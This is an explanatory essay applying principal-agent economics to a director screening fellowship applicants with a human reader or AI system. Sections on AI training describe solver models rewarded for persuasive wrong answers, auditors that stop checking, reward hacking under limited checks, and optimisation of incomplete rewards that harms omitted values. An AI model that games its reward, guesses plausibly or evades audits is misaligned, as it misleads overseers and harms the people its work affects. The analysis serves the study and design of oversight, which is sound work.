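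They begin with an evaluator who shares the principal's values but may have different beliefs. Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 that she should be willing to delegate every decision to him exactly when she *totally trusts* him. This means that for every quantity X and every threshold t,

E[X | he expects X to be at least t] ≥ t

where the expectation outside the bracket is hers. If she learned only that he expected an applicant's academic strength to be at least 70, for example, she would have to expect at least 70 as well. The AI system's raw scores would fail this test if she read them as its expectations, because applicants who score 70 or more have an average academic strength of only about 65. Shrinking the scores would fix the problem for academic strength, but total trust has to hold for every other quantity too.

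Herrmann and colleagues then allow the evaluator's values to differ from the principal's. They prove that universal delegation requires him to strictly prefer one option to another whenever she would, once she has taken into account what his beliefs and values reveal about the world. For any pair of options on which they disagree, the proof constructs a decision in which only that disagreement matters, and the principal loses by delegating it. The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows his own beliefs and values, and that options can be combined freely enough for such a decision to exist.

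The AI system fails this condition easily. Between Tomas, whose academic strength is 62 and fit is 68, and someone with a strength of 63 and a fit of 40, it would choose the second person, even though that person is worth 51.5 to the director and Tomas is worth 65. One such pair is enough to rule out universal delegation. Yet across the whole pool, the system's 50 choices are worth more to her than her own choices would be, minus the cost of her time.

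Limiting the kind of decision an evaluator makes can make delegation safe even when he and the principal disagree. In an example by Herrmann and colleagues, the principal thinks rain is 50% likely and will have the chance to buy a bet that pays 1 if it rains. The evaluator will say either 60% or 40%, but he is very underconfident, since it always rains when he says 60% and never when he says 40%. At a price of 0.90 he will refuse the bet even when rain is certain, whereas the principal would buy it if she knew his forecast. Whatever the price, she still does at least as well by letting him decide as by deciding without his forecast. At 0.90, for example, she would refuse the bet too.

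When the delegated decisions are all of one kind, the principal can compare the expected losses from her own mistakes with those from the evaluator's, over the cases she is likely to face. Screening for a single fellowship is an example, because the question is the same for every applicant. Disagreements about unusual pairs of applicants have little effect on the comparison because they are rare.

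An evaluator's powers can also change which cases arise. Herrmann and colleagues call this its *reach*. A system that can search publication databases might find excellent people who never applied, and this could outweigh considerable misalignment. It could also bring in a pool that it judges much less well. The director then has to compare her results on her own pool with the system's results on the pool it creates. If the system also advertises the fellowship, decides who is eligible and rewrites the criteria, she is delegating several kinds of decision, and a correlation measured on last year's applicants covers only one of them.

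## Which signals should count when an evaluator is rewarded or audited

So far the evaluator's aims have been fixed, and the director has only been able to decide how much to leave to him. She can also try to change his aims, by paying a human reader for good work or by training an AI system with rewards. Suppose she hires a reader to screen applications but can't see how carefully he reads. She sees only how the fellows he picks turn out, which depends partly on his care and partly on luck. She has to decide which results should affect his pay.

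### The informativeness principle

The standard answer comes from *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979). In its model, an agent privately chooses an action a, such as how much effort to make. The action and luck determine a result x, and the principal pays the agent s(x). The agent dislikes both effort and risk. His pay must depend on x to give him a reason to work, but the more it does, the more risk he bears and the higher the average pay he wants in return.

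Let f(x, a) be the probability density of the result x when the action is a, and let fₐ be the rate at which this density changes as a rises. If the principal is neutral toward risk, the best pay satisfies

1/U′(s(x)) = λ + μ × fₐ(x, a)/f(x, a)

where U′ is the value to the agent of a little more money. The constant λ sets the general level of his pay, and μ, which is always positive, reflects how much the principal would gain from more effort. The left side rises with pay, so the agent should earn more when the ratio fₐ/f is higher. This ratio measures how strongly the result points to more effort.

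When there are only two levels of effort, the principal can compare how likely an outcome is under each. Suppose a fellow succeeds 80% of the time if the reader was careful and 50% of the time if he skimmed. Success is then 1.6 times as likely after careful reading as after skimming, and failure is 0.4 times as likely, so the principal should pay more for success. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström calls it surprising that the best contract follows this logic of inference. The principal in the model already knows that the contract will make the agent work, so she has nothing to infer.

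If the principal also observes a second signal y, the ratio becomes fₐ(x, y, a)/f(x, y, a). She should use y only if it affects this ratio. It has no effect when

f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

because the action then appears only in the part without y. Statisticians call x a *sufficient statistic* in this case, meaning that y contains no further information about the action once x is known. The result is the *informativeness principle*: a further signal is worth using in the contract exactly when it reveals something about the agent's action that the existing measure does not.

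Burglary insurance is a simple example from the lecture. Suppose that locking the door makes a break-in less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes. The insurer should charge the customer a fixed amount for any break-in, to encourage locking, and pay the rest of the loss. The charge shouldn't depend on the size of the loss, which matters a great deal to the insurer but is no further evidence of whether the customer locked the door.

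Holmström's proof has two halves. If y is uninformative about the agent's action, the principal can replace pay that varies with y by a fixed payment for each x that the agent likes equally well. The agent makes the same effort, and the fixed payment costs her no more on average because he dislikes risk. If y is informative, she can raise his pay slightly when y indicates effort and lower it slightly when it doesn't, keeping the average the same for each x. For a very small change, the extra risk is negligible compared with the stronger incentive. Even a very noisy signal therefore has some value if it costs nothing to obtain.

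### Filtering out shared luck

A signal can be informative without depending on the agent's effort. Holmström's example is a repairman whose machine may break down because either a part he maintains or a part he can't influence fails. He should earn more if the part he can't influence failed, since his own part was still working at that point.

The reader's fellows similarly have good and bad years. Suppose their result is

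x = e + u + v

where e is the reader's effort, u is luck that affects every fellow that year, with a variance of 3, and v is luck specific to his fellows, with a variance of 1. He receives a fixed wage plus a share of x. In the linear model in Holmström's lecture, the best share is

1/(1 + rσ²c″)

where r is the agent's dislike of risk, σ² is the variance of the luck in the measure, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more burdensome. If r and c″ are both 1, the director should give the reader a share of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20.

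She also picked some fellows herself that year. Their result, y, contains the shared luck u plus separate luck with a variance of 1. The best correction subtracts 0.75y from x, which reduces the variance of the luck from 4 to 1.75. She can then raise the reader's share to 0.36. His pay goes up by 0.36 for each extra point his own fellows achieve and down by 0.27 for each point hers achieve. The next table shows the director and reader's combined gain after subtracting the burden of his effort and risk.

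| What the director observes | Variance of the remaining luck | Reader's share | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| His fellows' results | 4.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Also a very noisy sign of shared luck | 3.91 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Also her own fellows' results | 1.75 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Also the exact shared luck | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| His effort itself | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Holmström warns that people who work together may stop cooperating, or may collude, if such comparisons make their pay depend on outdoing each other. A reader who knew about the correction would also have a reason to want the director's own fellows to fail.

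### Limits of the principle

The very noisy signal in the table, whose total variance is 100, raises the joint gain by less than 2%, so it is worth using only if it costs little or nothing to collect. Holmström's 1979 paper notes that his result doesn't show how valuable a signal is. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb explain in *The value of informativeness for contracting* that the benefit of precision is hard to compare with its cost because economists typically can't solve for the best contract. To save money, Holmström suggests collecting the extra signal only after a bad result or at random.

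*The Informativeness Principle Under Limited Liability* (2014), by the same three economists, shows that the principle can also fail when the agent's pay can't fall below zero. Suppose careful reading costs the reader 3, he doesn't mind risk, and the director can't fine him. If care raises the chance of success from 50% to 80%, a bonus of 10 for each success makes care just worthwhile and costs her 8 on average. After a failure, she could check whether he missed an obvious warning in the file. Suppose he has missed one in 50% of failures if he was careful and in 80% if he skimmed. A missed warning is then evidence that he skimmed, but he already gets nothing after a failure, so she can't punish him further. Paying him for failures in which he missed no warning wouldn't help either, because these occur 10% of the time whether or not he is careful.

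A signal about successes would still be valuable. Suppose the reader's notes correctly predict the reason for a fellow's success in 60% of all cases if the reader is careful and 20% if he skims. The director could pay a bonus of 7.5 only in those cases, which would cost her 4.5 on average instead of 8.

The principle also doesn't rank different signals, because, as *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) points out, it only compares a set of signals with the same set plus some more. A director who can afford either a second reader's notes or an exit survey of the fellows, but not both, can't use it to choose between them. The proof also assumes that the agent has a single best response to the contract, which Holmström considered very difficult to verify outside specific cases.

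### Signals for paying and signals for choosing

The director does best to select candidates using the signal that correlates most strongly with their value, and to pay the reader using the signal that reveals most about his effort. Using the results of her own fellows in the reader's contract nearly doubles the joint gain from it, but those results don't help her choose between his candidates, because luck affects all of them alike.

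A signal can also be useful for choosing fellows but not for deciding what to pay the reader. Suppose the reader's only job is to check that applicants' degrees are genuine. The originality of a proposal could be the director's best guide to an applicant's value, but it doesn't show whether the reader checked the degree, so she should ignore it when she pays him.

Economists often compare signals using David Blackwell's ordering, which ranks one signal above another if it is at least as useful for every possible decision. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) credits Frøystein Gjesdal with showing in 1982 that a signal can be better for incentives without ranking higher in this ordering.

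Selecting people well and motivating them can also require different evaluators. Suppose the director uses an evaluator's report to decide after a year whether to renew each fellowship. A fellow's work reflects ability plus effort, and nobody knows a fellow's ability, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A replacement is worth −1, so the director would like to renew everyone with an ability above −1, or 84% of fellows. Most of them would be safe without trying hard. A stricter evaluator with a bar of 0 would reject some fellows worth keeping. But extra effort would be more likely to change the decision, so fellows would work about 65% harder if the burden of effort rises with its square.

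*Biased Performance Evaluation in a Model of Career Concerns* (Stepanov, 2015) finds that some bias is generally best for the principal, though less than would maximize effort. If renewal is worth 1 to a fellow, effort e lowers the fellow's payoff by e²/2, and the director values both years equally, the best bar is −0.5. The evaluator should be too strict when the principal would otherwise keep almost everyone, and too lenient when she would otherwise keep almost no one.

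### What carries over to a trained model

Training makes an AI system's rewarded outputs more likely, but the system has no wage and no dislike of risk. In Holmström's theory, the principal needs no second signal when the agent is risk-neutral. In the linear example with r = 0, the best share is 1 and the reader makes full effort however noisy the result is. Harris and Raviv (1979) prove more generally that monitoring a risk-neutral agent brings no gain.

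This conclusion requires the principal to base the agent's reward on the result she values. The director would have to wait years to see how her fellows turn out, so she has to reward a screening model on a proxy, such as its agreement with past panels. Without a good measure of the result she values, a second signal can still be valuable because it may cover something the proxy leaves out.

Filtering out luck is also still useful, but for a different reason. Noise in the reward slows a model's learning, because training needs more examples to average out the noise and identify which outputs get higher rewards. Reducing the noise variance from 4 to 1.75 would cut the number of examples needed for the same precision by about 56%. Group relative policy optimization, a common training method, generates several answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group, which removes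 the effect of the prompt's difficulty from the reward. The director made the same correction when she subtracted the results of her own fellows.

Limited liability matters less for a model, since a developer can make its reward as negative as she likes. But a huge penalty that occurs very rarely is a noisy training signal.

### Why an auditor stops looking

An *audit* is a costly check of a sample of the evaluator's decisions. It provides another signal about the evaluator, but the person or system that carries it out also responds to incentives. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a *solver*, which answers questions, and an *auditor*, which decides whether to have an answer checked. Both are AI models in training, so an incentive here means only that the reward makes a behavior more likely.

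A wrong but persuasive answer brings the solver an extra gain of Ω, because ordinary training often favors a plausible guess over admitting ignorance. The solver receives r_A unless an audit exposes a wrong answer, in which case it receives r_M. Training therefore pushes it toward right answers if

(chance of an audit) × (r_A − r_M) > Ω

The auditor gains r_catch for exposing a wrong answer, loses r_fp for auditing a right one, and pays r_audit for every audit. Training pushes it toward auditing if

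(share wrong) × r_catch − (share right) × r_fp > r_audit

Suppose Ω is 0.4, r_A is 1, r_M is −1, r_catch is 1, r_fp is 0.2 and r_audit is 0.1. If every answer were right, each audit would cost the auditor 0.3 and gain it nothing, so it would stop auditing. The solver would then do better by guessing, and once wrong answers became common, auditing would be worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which neither can gain by changing:

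share right = (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp) = 0.75

chance of an audit = Ω/(r_A − r_M) = 0.20

The share of right answers depends only on the auditor's rewards. If the director doubled the gap between r_A and r_M, the solver would still be right 75% of the time, but the auditor would check 10% of answers instead of 20%. To get more right answers, she has to make auditing more rewarding. Raising r_catch to 2 would increase the share to 86%.

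Two models in training may never settle at this equilibrium, because they don't tend to return to it after drifting away. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. A controller tries one of eight sets of rewards, lets both models adapt to it, measures how well the pair serves the principal, and then chooses the next set. The aim is to keep the solver honest with few audits, which no fixed set of rewards can sustain in this model as long as guessing brings any gain.

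### Cheap screening with random review

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a procedure for cases where a reliable check takes a lot of effort. The auditor gives every answer a light check and flags the doubtful ones. A judge, who might be a person, reviews all the flagged answers and a random sample of the others. The sample is drawn only after the auditor has decided what to flag, and neither model knows which answers are in it. When the judge finds an error that the auditor missed, both models can lose reward, so the auditor can't do well just by flagging nothing.

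Suppose the director's AI system assesses 1,000 applicants and gets 100 of them wrong. The auditor flags 80 assessments, of which 40 are wrong. The director reviews these 80 and a random 46 (5%) of the other 920, where she finds 3 more errors. Because she sampled one in 20 of the unflagged assessments, she multiplies the 3 errors by 20 and estimates 40 + 60 = 100 errors in total, or 10%. If she used the raw error rate among the 126 assessments she reviewed, she would get 43/126, or 34%, which is too high because the flagged assessments were more likely to be wrong. The estimate of 60 unflagged errors has a standard error of about 34. Reviewing 20% of the unflagged assessments would reduce it to about 15 but would take 138 more reviews.

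Random review discourages errors only if the penalty is large enough. If the auditor flagged nothing, the director would find each error with 5% probability, and the gap between r_A and r_M would have to exceed 0.4/0.05 = 8 to outweigh the solver's gain of 0.4 from guessing. With the auditor's help, she finds 43% of errors, and a gap of about 0.93 is enough. Holmström noted the extreme case in 1979, when he wrote that even a tiny chance of a check makes the agent behave if the check reveals the action exactly and the principal can impose very high penalties. The gaps of 8 and 0.93 are calculated for an accurate judge. If the judge makes mistakes and the auditor flags right answers more often than wrong ones, the procedure can punish honesty.

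### What happened in training

Agarwal and colleagues tested changing rewards, but not the random-review procedure, on programming problems where software tests could check every answer. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor wrote one test meant to expose a bug, or declined. Both started from the same small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The next table shows what share of all responses to 200 held-out problems were wrong programs.

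| Training method | Wrong programs at the end |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, default values | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards for right or wrong only | 60.8% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The rate was 61.9% at the start, so only the changing rewards made much difference. Much of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to attempt every problem, it failed on 86% of the ones it would have declined, compared with 58% of all problems, so it had mostly declined problems it would have got wrong.

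The results were less favorable on 400 problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. The solver trained with changing rewards gave wrong programs for 57% of them, against 84% for the one trained with right-or-wrong rewards, but it declined to answer so often that it solved fewer problems. On a scale that gave full credit for a right answer and a little for declining, it scored below the untrained model. In screening, every file the AI system declined to assess would go to the director, so fewer errors could mean much more reading for her. Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

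With the default rewards, the auditor was declining to test 99.7% of programs partway through training. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to right answers becoming common, but about 60% of the solver's responses to held-out problems were still wrong at the end of training. The rewards probably contributed. The auditor gained 1 for catching an error, lost 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an invalid test, and lost nothing for declining to test a wrong program. If it couldn't reliably write a test that exposed the bug, declining was safer even when most programs were wrong.

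### Correcting a cheap judge with a few human labels

The director may also want an audit to measure how well her AI system is doing. Suppose a cheap AI judge reads all 1,000 of the system's assessments and accepts 80% of them. She checks 100 at random and accepts 71, while the judge accepts 82 of the same 100. The judge is too generous by 11 points, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 11 = 69%. Statisticians call this method *prediction-powered inference*. It is better than relying on her 71% alone, because the judge's acceptance rate was higher on her sample (82%) than overall (80%), which suggests that her sample was slightly better than the rest.

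The 100 assessments must be a random sample. If she checked only suspicious ones, she would have to reweight them as in the previous example. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes another approach that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate. If the judge accepts 95% of good assessments and 45% of bad ones, an acceptance rate of 80% implies that (80 − 45)/(95 − 45) = 70% are good.

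How many human labels the judge can save depends on its correlation, ρ, with the true labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyze a version that gives the judge's scores the best possible weight. Even with unlimited free scores, it makes each human label worth at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 labels worth 133, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth 526. The director's AI score has a correlation of 0.57 with an applicant's value. If she wanted to estimate the average value of the whole pool, the score would make 100 of her own readings worth at most 147. Noise and misalignment are interchangeable again here, because both affect the result only through ρ. But the correction applies only to the average and doesn't show which applicants the AI system has misjudged, so it wouldn't help her find Tomas.

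Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the system it judges can at best halve the number of human labels needed. Suppose the AI system is right on 90% of files, and the judge's verdicts on it are also right 90% of the time. In the best case for the director, the judge objects to the 10% of files the system gets wrong and to another 10% that it gets right. Only half of the judge's objections are correct, and 100 labels with the judge are as useful as 180 without it. If the judge's mistakes are split evenly between missed errors and false objections, 100 labels are as useful as about 125. If the judge accepts everything, its verdicts are still right 90% of the time, but they save the director no labels.

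High agreement with human labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge is useful, and it doesn't guarantee that the judge will rank two systems correctly. If a judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time for both systems, its uncorrected scores can be 10 points too high for one and 10 points too low for the other, so it could reverse a true difference of almost 20 points. The risk is greatest when both systems are better than the judge. If each is right on every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right, the judge will rank them in the wrong order, because it marks the better system wrong each time that system correctly answers a question the judge gets wrong.

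In tests on two benchmarks with models from 2024 and earlier, Dorner and colleagues found that labels were rarely worth more than double. The main exceptions were strong judges assessing much weaker models. The limit of two doesn't depend on the generation of models, but it doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, for example, the limit rises to four. Checking whether a degree is genuine may be that easy, but judging whether an applicant fits the fellowship probably takes as much skill as the original assessment.

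Adding AI judges is a poor substitute for human labels if the judges make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that majority votes among judges were barely more accurate than a single judge, because the judges' errors were not independent. Stronger judges were less biased, but one of the best still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was reversed.

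A director who wants to find the best candidates, not just measure an average, has to correct the ranking itself. In one test in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a cheap judge with a budget of 120 found half of the items that belonged at the top. Correcting its bias raised that share to 61%, and doing so while also concentrating its comparisons near the cut-off raised it to 82%. A frontier model found all of them for about 42 cents, so for a single fellowship competition the director might as well pay for the better judge.

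## Evaluators rewarded on only part of what matters

So far the director's hired reader has had only one task, so any evidence of his effort could help her set his pay. Most screening jobs have several parts. Suppose she wants him to read files quickly, judge them as past panels would have, and look for unusual talent, such as a strong applicant with an unconventional career. She can measure his speed and his agreement with past decisions, but not how hard he looks for unusual talent, because nobody keeps a list of the people he overlooks.

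The standard model of such jobs comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). One of its examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect this to make teachers work harder. Critics prefer a fixed wage because they expect teachers paid by test scores to neglect whatever the tests don't measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

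### How pay for one task drains the other

Let t₁ be the reader's effort on routine work, which the director can measure, and t₂ his effort on searching for unusual talent, which she can't. Together they bring her a benefit B(t₁, t₂) and cost him a burden C(t₁, t₂). She observes t₁ plus a random error, and pays him a fixed wage plus w for each point of measured performance. He takes some pride in the job, so he does a certain amount of both tasks even if w is zero. He increases each kind of effort until one more unit isn't worth its burden to him, which means that

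C₁ = w and C₂ = 0

where C₁ and C₂ are the burdens of one more unit of routine work and of searching.

When the director raises w, he does more routine work. If the two tasks compete for his time and attention, this makes searching more tiring, so he cuts back on it until C₂ is zero again. Each extra unit of routine work displaces

k = C₁₂/C₂₂

units of searching. Here C₁₂ is how much a unit of routine work adds to the burden of further searching, and C₂₂ is how much a unit of searching adds to it. The extra unit of routine work is therefore worth B₁ − kB₂ to the director, where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of one more unit of each task.

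The best rate of pay balances this gain against the risk the reader bears. A small rise in w increases t₁ by 1/D times as much, where D = C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂ measures how quickly routine work becomes more burdensome once he has adjusted his searching. The director and reader together gain (B₁ − kB₂ − w)/D from this, and the extra risk costs them rσ²w, where r is his dislike of risk and σ² the variance of the error. Setting the two equal gives

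w = (B₁ − kB₂)/(1 + rσ²D)

If k is 0 and B₁ is 1, this formula reduces to the one for the reader's share when he had only one task. The next table assumes that a unit of searching is worth twice as much as a unit of routine work (B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 2), and that r, C₁₁ and C₂₂ are all 1.

| Searching displaced by each unit of routine work (k) | Best rate if the error has variance 1 | Best rate with no error |
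|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (routine work makes searching easier) | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.35 | −0.50 |

When k is 0.5, the director should pay nothing for routine work, even if she can measure it perfectly. When k is higher, the formula gives a negative rate, which is a penalty for routine work. The penalty is useless if the reader can freely lower his measured performance, for example by reporting fewer files than he read, so in that case she should also set the rate at zero.

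### When a fixed wage is best

In the extreme case, an hour of either task is equally tiring, so the burden depends only on the total hours. Any bonus for routine work then makes the reader spend all his time on routine work. Suppose instead that he gets a fixed wage, for which he will happily work 30 hours a week. He doesn't mind how he divides those hours, so the director can tell him how. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the fixed wage is best here, even if the reader doesn't mind risk.

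That condition is doubtful for screening, because a fellowship full of conventional good choices is still worth a lot. Suppose t₁ hours of routine work are worth 10√t₁ and t₂ hours of searching are worth 6√t₂. The best split of 30 hours is about 22 on routine work and 8 on searching, which is worth 63.9 in total. A reader who did only routine work would need almost 41 hours to match that. If searching were worth only 2√t₂, he would need about 31 hours, and a modest bonus might be enough to get him to work that long. The case for a fixed wage therefore depends on how much the director values the talent that her measures miss.

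The director can also change the jobs instead of the pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a principal with two agents should give one the most easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and the other the remaining tasks, with weaker incentives. The director could pay one reader by results for routine screening and pay another a fixed wage to look for unusual talent among the rejected files. Limiting the measured task also works. If she stops counting files beyond 20 a day, a fast reader has no reason to hurry past that number.

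Some evidence from business fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms by Anderson and Schmittlein, which found that the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales force was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. Independent sales representatives usually work on commission, which would be risky where sales are a poor measure of the job. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004), a study of car dealership managers' contracts, found that firms appear to base the main bonus on the best measure they have and to use other measures to balance the manager's tasks.

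### Distortion as an angle

George Baker proposed a way to measure how badly a reward fits the principal's goals. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) explains it with two vectors, f and g. f lists what one unit of each task is worth to the principal, and g lists how much one unit of each task raises the performance measure. Suppose a unit of routine work is worth 4 to the director and a unit of searching is worth 3, so f = (4, 3). If she measures only routine work, g = (1, 0).

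In this version, the tasks don't compete, and the reader does only what his pay rewards. His burden is ½t₁² + ½t₂², so he supplies effort in proportion to g. With no noise, the best rate of pay is

w = (|f|/|g|) × cos θ

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the vectors and θ is the angle between them. If θ is zero, the measure rewards the tasks in exactly the proportions the director wants. At 90 degrees it is useless to her. In the example cos θ = 0.8, which is an angle of 37 degrees.

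Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the joint gain, as a share of the best possible, is

cos²θ × 1/(1 + rσ²/|g|²)

The first factor is the harm from distortion, and the second is the harm from noise. The next table compares three measures of equal length, with r = 1 and an error variance of 1 for a single measurement.

| What the director measures | g | Angle | Share of best gain, one measurement | Average of four | No noise |
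|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work only | (1, 0) | 37° | 32% | 51% | 64% |
| Agreement with past decisions | (0.8, −0.6) | 74° | 4% | 6% | 8% |
| Total contribution | (0.8, 0.6) | 0° | 50% | 80% | 100% |

Agreement with past decisions does so badly because past panels usually rejected unusual applicants, so the reader's score falls each time he picks one. This gives him a reason to remove them from the shortlist, which the model treats as negative effort on searching. More measurements bring the director closer to the last column but do not change the angle.

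A noisy measure with a small angle can be as good as a precise one with a large angle only if the agent dislikes risk. In that case, the harms from noise and from the angle multiply, as in the selection model. An AI system doesn't dislike risk, so noise only slows its training, while the angle determines what it learns.

A high correlation with value doesn't guarantee a small angle. In Gibbons's example, a firm's accounting earnings may follow its share price closely because business cycles affect both, but paying managers for earnings would still encourage them to ignore the long run. Similarly, in years with many strong applicants, the director's files might be easier to read and her fellows more successful. Reading speed would then predict success, but a bonus for speed wouldn't lead to better fellows.

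The angle between f and g is the right one to use only if doing one task doesn't make the other harder or easier. Budde shows that the relevant angle in general is between the efforts the measure produces and the best efforts. If each unit of routine work made searching easier (k = −0.5), the measure of routine work alone would achieve 82% of the best gain without noise, instead of 64%. A narrow bonus therefore does less harm when a reader finds unusual people simply by reading carefully.

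### A reward function as an incomplete contract

In reinforcement learning, a developer writes or trains a reward function, which assigns a value to what an AI system does in each situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one, because people can't foresee every circumstance, extra detail takes work, and a court can't verify some of the things that matter. Developers have similar difficulties, and they don't know how to teach some goals. The paper therefore describes errors in reward functions as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

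One of their examples is a worker whose contract pays him for each box he carries across a room. He walks around a vase in his way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because of law, custom, his reputation and his conscience. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of these reasons to avoid the vase. Similarly, a human reader on a bonus for speed would probably still tell the director about a forged degree. A language model may have learned from human writing that forgery matters, but rewarding it only for agreement doesn't train it to act on that knowledge.

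Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that even if an AI system has no interests of its own, once training has begun, its stated reward plays the part that an employee's interests would. If the reward differs from what the developer wants, the system will act to increase it even when this leaves the developer worse off. They conclude, as in the multitask model, that a developer should sometimes weaken or omit a reward that would be easy to include. They also suggest adding broader results to the reward. The director could add her fellows' later work, although she would still learn nothing about the applicants she turned down.

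### When optimizing an incomplete reward lowers true value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a system that keeps changing the world to raise a reward that covers only some of the attributes people value. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so eventually one attribute can rise only if another falls. They prove that if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level.

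Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the feed starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the reward covers only the first two. As the system shifts resources toward those two, the feed might pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, the best possible state, with a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, the feed ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which leaves people worse off than at the start.

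The main theorem shows that value eventually falls below any given level, provided that an attribute omitted from the reward can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete reward if and only if any sufficiently large change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or bad. One set of sufficient conditions includes diminishing returns, where the value gained from resources spent on an attribute shrinks toward zero as the attribute grows.

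The loss doesn't occur if the system has to leave the omitted attributes unchanged, because every gain in a suitable reward is then a gain in true value. The principal can also prevent the loss by updating the reward regularly. At each update, she rewards the attributes where extra resources currently do the most good, and she adjusts the reward or stops the system before that changes. This works only if the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than she can react.

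A screener that only ranks candidates doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, because it can't lower applicants' fit to raise their academic strength. Fit and strength are unrelated in the director's pool, so the 50 people her AI system selects have the same average fit as everyone else. Selecting by strength would give her worse fellows than choosing at random only if each extra point of strength came with an average loss of more than one point of fit. Even then, she could do no worse than getting the 50 worst applicants in the pool.

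The theorem becomes relevant again when applicants respond to the score. They have limited time, and if the score ignores fit, next year's applicants may spend less of it developing work that suits the fellowship. The same is true if the system recruits or coaches candidates as well as scoring them. In these cases, revising the criteria every year would be a version of the regular updates.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, conclude that under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what she values. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. Their result concerns systems with a vast range of possible strategies,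 whereas a ranking system can only put applicants in order. It also doesn't cover systems trained to imitate human actions, such as a screener trained to reproduce past decisions.

### Training on a limited set of checks

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI training. They assume that good work has several qualities, that training checks only some of them, that training changes how the system behaves, and that the system has limited resources to divide among the qualities. In their model, the system's behavior follows a mixture of the checks and the principal's goals. They conclude that the system will put less effort into every unchecked quality than the principal would want.

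This neglect can be small or large, depending on how strongly the checks influence the system. Suppose an assessment has three equally important qualities, each worth the square root of the effort spent on it, and the checks cover two of them. The principal would give each quality a third of the effort. If the checks and her goals influence the system equally, the system gives the unchecked quality 11% of the effort, and she loses 4% of the value. If the checks have 90% of the influence, the unchecked quality gets about half a percent of the effort, and she loses 14% of the value.

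Wang and Huang also propose an index to predict the neglect before a system is used. The index for each quality is the weight the system gives it divided by the weight the principal gives it. In the example, with equal influence, the index is 1 for the checked qualities and 0.5 for the unchecked one, so it correctly identifies the quality at risk. But their rule that an index below 1 means too little effort can fail. If the checks gave the two checked qualities slightly less weight than the principal does, their index would be 0.95, yet each would get too much effort, 44% instead of 33%.

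Wang and Huang's result needs a stronger assumption than a small number of checks. They argue that one overall score covers only one quality, however sophisticated the judge. But if the director scored sample files by their total value to her, that single number would reward every quality in the right proportion, and the angle would be zero. A quality is neglected when it has no effect on the score, as when past panels ignored fit in their decisions. The director should therefore ask which qualities affect her labels, rather than how many separate scores she has.

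A second result is that a fixed number of checks per tool can cover a smaller share of a system's qualities as it gains tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that work together. If all pairs interact, 5 tools create at least 15 qualities and 20 tools create at least 210. A developer who writes three checks per tool could cover all 15 with 5 tools, but only 60 of the 210 (29%) with 20. A screener that searches databases, writes to referees and summarizes their replies has many more combinations to check than one that only reads a file and returns a score. The number of unchecked combinations doesn't show how many of them matter, however.

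### Whether a trained model has effort to divide

The reader neglects unusual talent because his hours are limited. A scoring model doesn't get tired, and it may do the same amount of computing for every file regardless of which qualities it scores. The multitask model may therefore not seem to apply to scoring models.

An evaluator can ignore an unrewarded quality even when its attention isn't scarce. In Gibbons's version, routine work takes nothing away from searching, but the reader still doesn't search because nothing rewards it. Training likewise puts no pressure on a model to detect a quality that never affects its reward. Scarcity matters for the further claim that rewarding one quality more strongly reduces the attention the system gives another.

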